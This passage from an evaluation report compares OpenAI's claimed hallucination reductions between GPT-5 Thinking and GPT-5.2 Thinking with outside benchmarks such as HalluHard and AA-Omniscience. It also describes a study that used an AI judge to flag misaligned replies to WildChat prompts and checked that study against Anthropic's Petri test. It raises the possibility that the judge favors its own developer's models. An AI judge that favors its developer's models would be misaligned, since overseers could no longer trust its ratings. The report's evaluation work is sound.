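OpenAI could make WildChat much more useful by running its own factuality grader on both WildChat and production traffic for one pair of models and publishing both results. Outsiders would then know how far to trust the comparisons they run on WildChat. This would reveal no private conversations and would complement the audits in the previous section.

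The method also works across companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag replies it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's automated alignment test, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of those models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge could still favor OpenAI models. Switching to o3 as the judge changed the order of only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this does little to rule out that bias.

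### OpenAI's claims beside outside results

GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking are the best pair for a direct comparison, because OpenAI and HalluHard both tested them. The OpenAI figures below come from AIgazine's report on the GPT-5.2 system card. The HalluHard figures are for the models without search.

| Measure | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Relative reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
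| OpenAI: false claims | 1.1% | 0.8% | 27% |
| OpenAI: answers with a major error | 7.3% | 5.8% | 21% |
| HalluHard: average of four fields | 64.8% | 53.8% | 17% |
| HalluHard: law | 46.9% | 33.5% | 29% |
| HalluHard: coding | 41.2% | 32.2% | 22% |
| HalluHard: research | 87.3% | 75.3% | 14% |
| HalluHard: medicine | 83.8% | 74.0% | 12% |

Every row shows an improvement, and the sizes are broadly similar. OpenAI's claim-level rates are so low that rounding alone could put its 27% figure anywhere from 19% to 35%. HalluHard's results for law and coding fall within that range, while those for research and medicine fall below it. The outside test supports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.2 makes fewer errors, but suggests that the improvement on difficult questions may be somewhat smaller than the company's figure.

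The absolute rates differ widely, with HalluHard's average for GPT-5.2 Thinking at 67 times the share of false claims that OpenAI reports. Both figures could be right, because HalluHard's questions are harder and its rule on citations is strict. But either figure alone would give readers a very misleading idea of how often the model is wrong in general.

None of the tests in the table above compares GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.5 Instant on long medical, legal or financial answers. The election study found that about one in ten of ChatGPT's answers to voting questions in October 2026 were wrong, but it has no earlier figure for comparison, so it cannot confirm or refute the 52.5%. It does give voters a reason to check what ChatGPT tells them about deadlines.

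AA-Omniscience can help with other pairs of models if its charts include both. Subtracting a model's net score from its accuracy gives the number of wrong answers per 100 questions, which is easier to interpret than the hallucination rate. If wrong answers fall while accuracy holds steady or rises, the newer model is better at short questions, whether the error rate is calculated over all questions or only attempted ones. If both fall, the newer model may just be declining to answer more often.
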